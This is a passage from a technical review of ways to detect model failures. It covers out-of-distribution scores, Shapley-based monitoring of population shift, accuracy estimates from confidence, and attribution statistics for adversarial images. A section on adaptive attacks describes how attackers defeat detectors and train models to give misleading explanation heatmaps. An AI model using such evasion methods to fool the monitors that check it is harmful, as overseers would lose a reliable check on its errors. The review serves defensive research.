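If the first axis is the only typical direction, a gradient of (3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6, and so does (30, 40). A low score suggests an OOD image. By default, GradPCA uses the gradient of the highest logit. For the last layer's weights, this gradient is the feature vector in the predicted class's positions and zero elsewhere, so a last-layer version would again need no backward pass. GradPCA can also use other layers.

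Seleznova and colleagues also tested GAIA on pairs of networks with similar accuracy, one pretrained on a large general dataset and the other trained from scratch. GAIA came closer to the best methods on the networks trained from scratch. On the pretrained networks, methods that compare an image with the structure of the training data did better. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities GAIA looks for, which would limit its use on the many classifiers that start from a pretrained network.

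### Standing in current benchmarks

The choice of OOD images strongly affects these results. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests detectors on fixed sets of "near" and "far" images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the near images are photographs of other objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the paper groups the sets by how well detectors performed on them. The table gives AUROCs. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes.

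| Training data | Shift | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.549 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.576 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.728 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.843 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.730 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.903 |

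GradNorm beat MSP in only one of the eight comparisons, the one with far out-of-distribution images on full ImageNet. That setting is also the most similar to Huang and colleagues' original test. GradNorm beat the energy score there by less than 0.01, and ASH reached 0.957. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm was only slightly better than guessing.

More recent comparisons show similar results. *BootOOD* (2025) reports AUROCs for GradNorm of 0.538 on near images and 0.586 on far ones with a CIFAR-10 network. In an ImageNet comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), GradNorm's false-positive rates were 82.7% on near images and 66.5% on far ones, compared with 54.8% and 35.4% for MSP.

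GAIA does not appear in the OpenOOD results. Its largest gains came on images that OpenOOD counts as far from CIFAR, such as house numbers and textures. GAIA-Z's worst CIFAR results were on TinyImageNet, which OpenOOD counts as near.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors, including GradNorm and GAIA-A, on medical and industrial images with small artefacts, such as ink beside a skin lesion. Most detectors did significantly worse when the artefact's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on. For Mahalanobis distance on a skin-lesion classifier, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. They ruled out other differences between the images as the cause by changing only the artefacts' colour in the same images.

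Anthony and colleagues group GradNorm and GAIA-A with detectors that use the network's output or its last features. On average, this group lost less accuracy than detectors that use other internal features. But if black ink barely affects the classifier's calculations, it may barely affect the gradients of class scores either, so detectors that use those gradients could miss it.

### New inputs and wrong predictions

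A good OOD detector can still miss most of a classifier's errors. Every prediction on an image from a new class is wrong, but a classifier also makes mistakes on familiar classes. The ImageNet network in OpenOOD has an accuracy of 76.18%. If it received 9,000 images of familiar classes and 1,000 of new ones, it would make about 2,144 mistakes on the first group and 1,000 on the second. A perfect detector of new classes would find only 32% of the errors.

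A model can also classify an unusual image correctly. In a second version of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and other unusual examples of familiar classes, and counted them as normal. They found that all current detectors had serious difficulty with this version.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores, including GradNorm, on OOD detection and failure detection. To keep the tasks separate, they compared OOD images only with normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Probability-based scores such as MSP were best at finding ordinary mistakes on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For OOD images, energy and the highest logit did best on near shifts with convolutional networks, while scores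 that measure an image's position among the training features became stronger on far shifts.

On the vision transformers, GradNorm appeared in the groups of best scores only once, for a far shift, but four times after Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier filtered each image's features to keep only the directions typical of its predicted class.

Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues test only OOD detection in their main experiments, so the results don't show what GradNorm or GAIA adds to MSP for detecting ordinary mistakes.

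## Detecting a shift in a whole population from Shapley values

GradNorm and GAIA score one image at a time. A bank that screens loan applications with a model may also want to know whether this month's applicants differ so much from earlier ones that someone should recheck the model. It may take years to learn who repaid, so the bank can't measure accuracy right away. A population monitor instead compares a batch of new inputs with older data. It can raise one alarm for the whole batch, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

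Many monitors compare the inputs themselves or the model's predictions. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare Shapley values, which divide each prediction's difference from the average prediction among the features. They define explanation shift as a statistical difference between the Shapley values for old and new data. Their detector works as follows:

1. Train the model on old, labelled data.
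2. Compute Shapley values for a held-out part of the old data and for the new batch.
3. Train a second classifier, here a logistic regression, to tell from a case's Shapley values whether the case is old or new.
4. Measure the second classifier's AUROC on cases left out of its training.

The AUROC measures how well the second classifier separates new cases from old ones. It doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. A value near 0.5 means the old and new explanations look alike, and a higher value signals a shift. How high the value must be depends on the batch size. With 100 old and 100 new test cases, the standard error under no shift is about 0.04, so an AUROC of 0.58 is borderline. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.013, and 0.58 is clear evidence of a shift. The second classifier's coefficients also show which features' contributions changed.

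### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a model has learned to output the product of two features, x₁x₂. In the old data, the features are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only x₁ is known, the expected output is x₁ × 0 = 0, and the same holds for x₂. Each feature therefore contributes nothing when added first and x₁x₂ when added second, so the Shapley values are

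φ₁ = φ₂ = ½ x₁x₂

Suppose the correlation between the features now rises from 0 to 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, so testing one feature at a time can't detect the change. But the average of x₁x₂ equals the correlation, so the average of each Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.1.

Mougan and colleagues tried this with a tree-based model and 50,000 cases from each distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the distribution of one variable in two samples. The p-values were 0.33 and 0.60 for the two features, and below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for the Shapley values of both features.

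The example shows a weakness of one-variable tests, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are needed. Each Shapley value here is half the prediction, so monitoring the predictions would reveal the same shift. Testing the correlation directly would also work, since 0.2 is more than 40 standard errors from zero with this much data. The Shapley values changed only because the model had learned an interaction. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value depends only on how far that feature is from its average in the old data, so a new correlation doesn't change the distribution of its Shapley values.

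The second kind of shift affects a feature the model doesn't use. Mougan and colleagues added a third feature that had no effect on the target, then raised it by 1 in all the new data. The KS test detected the change in the input but found no difference in the predictions or the Shapley values. An unused feature always has a Shapley value of zero, so the detector avoids a false alarm here. But a feature the model ignores can still affect the right answer. If a loan model ignores the applicant's industry, a rise in applications from a failing industry could make the model less accurate without changing any Shapley value.

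In the third case, the model's prediction is the sum of two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. In the new data, the features swap ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, but the first feature's Shapley values, which were between −0.5 and 0.5, are now between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Change | Each input alone | Predictions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
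| Correlation rises in the product model | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Unused feature rises by 1 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two features swap ranges | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

The Shapley detector can therefore combine advantages of the other two monitors. When predictions change, at least one Shapley value must change too, because the values add up to the prediction minus a constant.

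### Comparison with input and prediction monitors

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compared the detector with seven other monitors. In a synthetic test, the correlation between two features gradually rose. In a test on US census data, a model trained without one ethnic group predicted income on new data in which that group's share gradually grew. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's score and the size of the shift, so 1 means the score rose steadily with the shift.

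| Monitor | Synthetic data | Census, logistic regression | Census, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KS test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
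| Classifier on Shapley values | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Shapley detector was at or near the top in all three columns, but measuring the distance between predictions worked nearly as well without using explanations. On the census data, the simple KS test on inputs did just as well as the Shapley detector.

If the classifier on inputs was also a logistic regression, that may explain why it did badly on the synthetic data. A logistic regression can only add up weighted features, and a change in correlation alone leaves the average of every such sum unchanged. The Shapley values gave the detector the product of the features directly. A fairer comparison would add that product to the inputs or use a more flexible classifier.

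These correlations also don't measure how often a monitor would detect a shift. A score that rose steadily from 0.500 to 0.501 would have a correlation of 1 but be useless. Mougan Navarro gives AUROCs for a new batch in which half the people came from an unseen group. They ranged from 0.520 to 0.625 across seven types of model and six types of detector, so a detector would need a fairly large batch to detect the change reliably.

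The results also depended on the model's complexity. Decision trees only one or two levels deep barely reacted to the new group, while deeper trees reacted more. LIME detected shifts about as well as SHAP but took far longer to compute.

Another experiment trained models on Californians in 2014 and applied them to people in every state in 2018. When the task was to predict who had stayed at the same address for a year, the detector's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for most states and higher for Puerto Rico, where citizenship contributed most to the difference. When the task was to predict long commutes, the most unusual place was Puerto Rico in the 2023 paper but Kansas in the thesis, with no explanation for the discrepancy. These comparisons don't show whether the models were less accurate where the detector found a shift.

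All the thesis's experiments on explanation shift use tabular data. Mougan Navarro writes that its usefulness for images and text remains an open question.

### What the alarm leaves unknown

Suppose a model predicts that a patient is ill whenever their blood test is positive. In the old data, half the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The model is therefore right 80% of the time, and 60% of tests are positive. In the new batch, 78% of tests are positive.

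This could happen in two ways. If patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as before, accuracy falls slightly, to 78%. If the test works as before but 80% of the new patients are ill, accuracy rises to 86%. The inputs, predictions, Shapley values and confidence scores are identical in both cases, so a monitor that uses only these can't distinguish the fall in accuracy from the rise.

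Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without labels from the new data, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be worked out only under assumptions that fix how inputs relate to right answers there. That relation can change while the inputs stay the same, which researchers call concept shift. For example, if a recession makes the same kinds of borrower more likely to default, a fixed model gives them the same predictions and the same Shapley values as before.

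The claims for explanation shift became more modest over time. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, presented it as a better way to detect changes in predictive performance. Its example of concept shift, however, required training a second model on labels from the new data. The 2023 paper and the thesis both say that the method can't predict a loss of performance. Mougan Navarro uses uncertainty estimates to detect such losses in regression models, and explanations only to find the cause. Similarly, heatmaps for chest X-rays changed between hospitals, but the changes didn't track errors.

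An alarm for a whole population also doesn't show who is affected. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, altered the age and race columns in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. The share of non-reoffenders that a model wrongly flagged rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group, and age was not among the five most important SHAP features before or after the change.

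On a synthetic dataset, noise lowered another model's AUROC from 0.947 to 0.846, while its top five SHAP features stayed in the same order. This is a good reason to distrust stable feature rankings, but Zafar and colleagues did not test a classifier on the full Shapley values, which can change a great deal even when the ranking does not.

They also treat SHAP monitoring as having failed in some cases where it correctly raised no alarm. When they added noise to a survey of household spending, a monitor of the inputs raised an alarm, but the SHAP ranking barely changed. The model's AUROC stayed at 0.870, so there was no loss of performance to detect. Their combined system raised an alarm in all 22 of its reported tests, but they didn't test it on unchanged data to measure false alarms.

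### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Confidence scores can provide an estimate of accuracy as well as an alarm. The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean MSP over the new batch, which is too high if the model is overconfident. *Difference of confidences*, the method in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), starts from the accuracy measured on old data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

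estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Garg and colleagues instead choose a threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the old accuracy. They then estimate the new accuracy as the share of new cases above the same threshold.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on old data, and its average confidence falls from 0.90 on that data to 0.82 on new data. Average confidence gives an estimate of 82% for accuracy on the new data. The difference method subtracts the fall in confidence from the old accuracy, which gives 72%. If 80% of old cases but only 65% of new ones have a confidence above 0.75, the threshold method gives 65%. Garg and colleagues found their estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets.

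*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and then combines several confidence scores. This cut the error of its performance estimates by 43% in real-world image classification. The method can also estimate how many cases of a particular disease a model misses, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

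All these estimates depend on assumptions about the shift. In the blood-test example, a calibrated model would have an average confidence of 0.78 on the new patients. That matches its accuracy if a given test result still implies the same chance of illness, but is 8 percentage points too low if the only change is that more patients are ill. *When to Trust a PFN* likewise lists concept shift as undetectable without test labels.

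Mougan Navarro's comparison doesn't include any of these accuracy estimates, so it is unclear what Shapley values would add to them. Shapley values could at least help find the cause of an estimated loss in performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses them to divide the estimated change in performance among the features that shifted. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) instead reproduces the shift on old data with known labels and measures the model's performance on that data. Treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline generally improved its estimates.

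### Warnings before a failure

An explanation could still be useful if it changed before the predictions got worse. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this on models that classify graphs (networks of nodes and connections). They used learned importance scores for the connections rather than Shapley values. They defined failure as conformal prediction sets containing the right answer less often than promised.

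Their idea was that a model may be able to recognise a class from either of two patterns. If the first pattern gradually disappears, the model relies more on the second, and its explanations change while its predictions stay correct. The predictions fail only when the second pattern disappears too.

In four kinds of gradual drift, a pair of explanation scores gave a median early warning of 8 to 14.5 time steps. The first measured how much importance the original connections had lost. In one kind of drift it reacted 14 steps too late, so Szandala and Raczkowski added a second score for how importance moved between types of connection. The average entropy of the model's predictions never gave an early warning.

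An early warning didn't require explanations. With thresholds that produced no false alarms on harmless changes, a monitor of the graphs' structure gave a warning 8 steps before the failure, while the first explanation score gave one 3 steps before. The explanation score also needed a model that could work without the first pattern. When that pattern's nodes disappeared, the score gave a median warning of 29 steps for the 18 models that passed a test of this ability. For the other 12, it typically reacted after the failure across the gradual drifts.

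The first score missed another harmful change, in which unrelated connections became more common. The conformal guarantee failed in all 30 runs, but the first score never raised an alarm, while the second raised an alarm in 29 of the runs.

Szandala and Raczkowski also used real Bitcoin transactions. When they introduced a gradual change, the first score detected it in all 15 runs, with a median warning of 27 steps, and raised no false alarms on 15 unchanged streams. The data also contained a real disruption, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, after which the model failed to recognise new illicit transactions. Neither explanation score raised an alarm for it in any of the 15 runs.

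## Saliency entropy and other attribution statistics for adversarial images

Population shifts are usually accidental, but adversarial images are designed to make the classifier wrong. Many attacks keep raising the wrong class's probability after the label has changed, which can make confidence higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. In Kalita and Singh's strongest attack, MSP had an AUROC of 0.023. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also note in *Learning to Verify* that MSP and energy can miss attacks that produce confident mistakes. A second signal could therefore help more here than it does with ordinary errors.

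An AUROC of 0.023 is still informative, because reversing the score gives 0.977. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would therefore have caught most of those images. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the wrong class barely ahead of the right one, so a detector can catch it by flagging low confidence instead. Confidence is useless only when attacked and clean images have about the same range of confidence. An attribution statistic could add the most on those images, but few studies test them.

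### The entropy of a saliency map

In *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps* (2019), Yap, Xu and Prabhu proposed a detector that needs only one backward pass. They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and measured the entropy of the resulting map. They expected the map to focus on the main object for a clean image and to be more scattered for an attacked one.

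The experiment used ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. One attack pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class and stopped when the network predicted that class. The other, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changed every pixel by ε in a single step.

| Images | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.27 bits |
| Targeted attack | 15.46 bits |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 15.50 bits |
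| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 15.51 bits |

The printed formula doesn't match the saliency entropy defined earlier, because its p_i is the share of pixels that have the value i rather than the share of attribution that falls on pixel i. If four pixels have equal attributions, saliency entropy is at its maximum of 2 bits, but the printed formula gives 0 because all the pixels have the same value. With 256 brightness levels, the printed formula could give at most 8 bits, so the software probably produced totals near 15 by measuring how attribution was spread across the map. Counting every exact decimal value separately could also produce such totals.

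If the figures do measure spread, they correspond to attribution spread evenly over 79% of a 224 × 224 map for clean images and 90% to 93% for attacked ones. Whether that difference is useful depends on how much entropy varies from image to image, but Yap and colleagues report only the averages. If the entropies of clean and attacked images were both normally distributed, with means 0.24 bits apart, the AUROC would be 0.96 with a shared standard deviation of 0.1 bits and 0.71 with one of 0.3 bits.

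They also don't compare entropy with confidence. The targeted attack stopped when the label changed, so MSP might have caught many of those images. They don't include a random-noise control either. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 26 levels out of 255. That is a large change, and random noise of that size might scatter the gradients too. If it does, the detector would also flag grainy photographs.

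### ML-LOO

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) computed leave-one-out attributions for the predicted class's probability and measured how widely they varied within one image. They tried three measures of spread: the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) and the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

These measures can rank two maps differently. Suppose map A has attributions of 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40, while map B has −0.10, −0.05, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15.

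| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| MAD | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| IQR | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Saliency entropy | 0.58 bits | 2.09 bits |

Map A depends almost entirely on one pixel. That pixel dominates the standard deviation but has no effect on the IQR, which ignores the extremes. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, all three measures of dispersion tended to be higher for attacked images, and the IQR worked slightly better than the other two.

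Unlike entropy, these measures also depend on the overall size of the attributions, which ties them to confidence. Suppose that hiding a pixel lowers a two-class classifier's logit margin by 1. If the margin falls from 4 to 3, the probability drops from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attribution is 0.029. If the margin falls from 1 to 0, the attribution is 0.231, about eight times as large. A high IQR may therefore just mean that the prediction was uncertain.

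This would explain why the single-layer detector failed on a harder test. Yang and colleagues varied attack strength so that attacked and clean images had about the same range of confidence, and IQR no longer separated the two groups well.

Their solution was to compute attributions for units inside the network as well. An attacked image is nearly identical to the original in its pixels, and its internal features move away from the original's gradually, layer by layer. Yang and colleagues expected the middle layers to show uncertainty even when the final answer is confident. For a hidden unit n with output f_n, the attribution is

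φ_i = f_n(x) − f_n(x with x_i = 0)

Multi-layer leave-one-out (ML-LOO) reuses the same altered copies of the image, so it requires no extra runs. A logistic regression, trained on 1,000 attacked images and their 1,000 originals, combines the dispersion of the different units into one score.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how distances grow between an image's features and those of its neighbours. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that produces a wrong label, and JSMA changes only a few pixels.

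| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| FGSM | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 |
| Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| Projected gradient descent, mixed confidence | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.953 |

On the first four attacks, ML-LOO had little room to improve on LID, so the mixed-confidence attacks are better evidence that attributions can add information. Confidence should be nearly useless on the mixed Carlini–Wagner images, and two other detectors that also use hidden layers and labelled attacks did much worse than ML-LOO. But Yang and colleagues didn't compare ML-LOO with MSP or combine the two.

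The detection rates are less impressive when false alarms have to be rare. ML-LOO caught 42% of the mixed Carlini–Wagner images when it flagged 5% of clean images. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.958 on the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack but caught only 7% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

ML-LOO also did worse on some attacks that were missing from its training data. Training it only on Carlini–Wagner images lowered its AUROC on FGSM from 0.997 to 0.796, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 4% of FGSM images instead of 82%. Its AUROC was still at least 0.98 on three other new attacks.

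### Masking the most influential pixels

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) compute integrated gradients, black out the pixels with the highest attributions and check whether the label changes. The method resembles attribution-based confidence, which several of the same researchers developed, but it hides the top pixels instead of choosing pixels at random. The table shows how often the label changed.

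| Images | MNIST digits, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 68% | 71% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |

Used as a yes-or-no warning on ImageNet, a label change after masking gives an AUROC of 0.69 for projected gradient descent and 0.82 for Carlini–Wagner. A third of clean photographs also changed label, so the false-alarm rate is high. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool both search for very small changes, which may leave the wrong class only slightly ahead, so MSP might have caught many of the same images. Jha and colleagues don't compare masking with MSP or with hiding random pixels.

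The method worked best on visible patches. Jha and colleagues added a patch designed to make a network label any scene "banana", and it succeeded on 347 of 1,000 photographs. Masking the 0.4% of pixels with the highest attributions changed the label of 99.7% of those 347. Most of these pixels lay on the patch, so masking them removed part of the attack.

Jha and colleagues expected attacks to concentrate attribution on a few features, while Yap and colleagues and Yang and colleagues expected attacks to scatter it. Concentration makes sense for a patch, because the cause of the mistake is in one place. For changes spread over the whole image, the masking results show only that the label was fragile, not that attribution was concentrated.

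Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, dropped attributions and moved a dark square across the whole image. At each of n positions, they compute the entropy of the class probabilities, and the score is the average:

H = (1/n) Σ_i (−Σ_j p_ij log₂ p_ij)

where p_ij is the probability of class j with the square at position i. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives its top class a probability of 0.99 at three positions and 0.5 at the fourth. The entropies are 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 1 bit, so the score is 0.31. Attacked CIFAR-10 images had higher scores than clean ones under nine attacks. Detection accuracy was above 62% in most tests and reached 96.5% in the best one. An image that already has low confidence without the square would also score high, so a comparison with the entropy of the unmasked prediction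 would show how much the masking adds.

### Signals that change direction

Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) found that the dataset can determine whether a high or a low attribution statistic is suspicious. In *SoK*, their survey of explanation methods in computer security, they computed gradient maps for clean images and for images attacked with projected gradient descent, and chose a threshold for each dataset.

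| Statistic | Attack on MNIST if | Attack on CIFAR-10 if |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | above 0.011 | below 0.75 |
| Coefficient of IQR | below 0.925 | below 0.5 |

With these rules, MAD caught 82% of attacked MNIST digits and 94% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. But a MAD of 0.9 counts as clean on CIFAR-10 and as an attack on MNIST, so the MNIST rule would flag CIFAR-10 images for the same values that mark them as clean. With the coefficient of IQR, usually defined as the IQR divided by the sum of the two quartiles, attacked images fell on the same side of the threshold in both datasets, but the threshold itself differed.

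The CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, who found a higher MAD for attacked images on the same dataset. They used a different attack and leave-one-out attributions. Confidence might explain the conflict, though neither study tests this. If an attack makes the network extremely confident, probability-based attributions shrink and MAD falls, while an attack that only just changes the label makes the attributions larger.

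Results also depended on the attribution method. In the survey, integrated gradients didn't separate clean from attacked images on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues also interviewed two security experts, one of whom saw little difference between the clean and attacked heatmaps.

*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) retested the single-layer detector from Yang and colleagues, using integrated gradients. Its average AUROC was 0.90 on MNIST, 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.45 and 0.47 on two ImageNet networks. The retest didn't cover the multi-layer version, and Yang and colleagues had found integrated gradients less effective than leave-one-out. But leave-one-out would be very slow on ImageNet, because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values and each needs its own run of the model.

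There is another reversal on ImageNet that the averages don't show. On one network, the detector had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.59 for projected gradient descent but 0.11 for Carlini–Wagner. Reversing the second score would give 0.89, so attributions varied much less than usual on those images. This may be weak evidence about attributions, because MagNet, a detector that tries to reconstruct the image and uses no attributions, had an AUROC of 0.03 on the same Carlini–Wagner images. A difference in how the researchers prepared the images could have affected both detectors.

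PASA adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits and the attribution map change. It flags the image if either change falls on the wrong side of its threshold. On MNIST, noise changed the logits and attribution maps more for attacked images than for clean ones, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it changed them more for clean images. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues attribute this to where clean images lie relative to the boundaries between classes. They also set the noise 30 times higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, which could be part of the cause.

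With a direction chosen for each dataset, PASA had average AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.93 on the two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.87 and 0.79 on ImageNet. MagNet scored 0.79 on the first CIFAR-10 network and did better than PASA on MNIST.

It's less clear how much of this comes from the attribution map. For a network with one layer, F(x) = H(w · x), Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues show that the integrated gradient of feature i is

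R_i = [F(x) − F(x̄)] × w_i (x_i − x̄_i) / Σ_j w_j (x_j − x̄_j)

where x̄ is the baseline input. The bracket is the change in the output, and the fraction only divides that change among the features. They conclude that the change in the map is roughly proportional to the change in the output, which PASA already measures. A deep network need not follow this rule, but it is a reason to expect the two measurements to overlap.

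Some attacks leave traces that a detector can find without using the attacked classifier. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 statistics of the image, such as its frequencies, edges and textures, and gives them to a simple classifier. It reports high accuracy even on attacks missing from the training data. An attribution detector should have to beat both this kind of baseline and MSP.

### Attackers who know the detector

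All the results so far come from attacks aimed at the classifier alone. One expert in the survey warned that an attacker could also shape the distribution of attributions. *GraphRectify* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which detectors that look reliable on fixed attacks often fail once the attacker takes them into account.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured the size of the problem in November 2026 by attacking each detector with knowledge of its score. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. The table gives AUROCs. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, and the activation detector is a logistic regression on the network's internal activations.

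| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Energy | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| Mahalanobis, simplified | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| Activation detector | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.370 |
| Trained verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 |

In Kalita and Singh's tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.875 on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, against an attack not designed to evade it. The networks and the exact formula differ, but the fall from 0.875 to 0.006 is too large for those differences alone to explain.

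The verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks designed to fool both. It flags a prediction when it gives the classifier's answer a low probability. It missed between 51% and 57% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, it missed 96% when the attack used a different kind of limit on the size of the change to the image. Without this training, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in one test.

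Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns of internal activations to make the training attacks harder. This improved the verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the version without the patterns detected attacks better, with an AUROC of 0.832 against 0.791. They didn't test detectors based on attribution maps, so we don't know how far the performance of saliency entropy or ML-LOO would fall. Both are computed from the network that the attacker already controls, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than MSP or Mahalanobis distance. However, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues report that PASA stayed competitive against an attacker who knew about it, and that attacking both of its measurements took more computation.

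AmI, an explanation-based detector from 2018, has had several independent tests. It finds the units in a face-recognition network that respond to features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them and weakens the rest. If this changes the network's prediction, AmI flags the image. Nicholas Carlini reported in 2019 that a stronger attack defeated it.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) found that AmI's published results depended on a setting that controls how much the chosen units are strengthened. With the default value of 60, AmI caught 19% of the images in one patch attack, not the published 97%. Ma and Ye reproduced the 97% with a value of 8, but other attacks needed values between 8 and 19, so someone who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't choose the right value.

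The original test also contained only attacked images, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Ma and Ye's counts suggest these could be a serious problem. With a value of 5, AmI caught the three Carlini–Wagner images it had missed at the default setting, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the network still classified correctly. At the default setting, it flagged 10 of 4,251 such images.

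An attacker can also target the explanation itself. Gan and colleagues cite an attack that evades attribution-based detectors by giving an altered image an explanation similar to a clean image's. Someone who controls the training can also make the model produce misleading explanations. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes models trained to produce heatmaps that highlight the edges of the image, whatever it shows. The target map for this training has an entropy of 3.35 bits, the average that earlier work measured for some models trained with saliency maps. A check on entropy alone could therefore accept a map that highlights the wrong part of every image.

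## Attribution graphs and errors in language-model reasoning

ML-LOO detected attacks better when Yang and colleagues measured attributions for units inside the network as well as for its output. An attribution graph goes further and records how strongly a language model's internal features influenced one another and, eventually, the next word. Several groups have tested whether properties of this graph reveal mistakes in the model's reasoning.

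### Building the graph

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a logit, or score, for every possible next token.

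A single unit in an MLP can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP that has many more features but activates only a few at a time. In the notation of *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), it approximates the MLP's output as

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b

where x is the residual stream entering the MLP, f_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is the direction in which that feature pushes the residual stream, and b is a constant.

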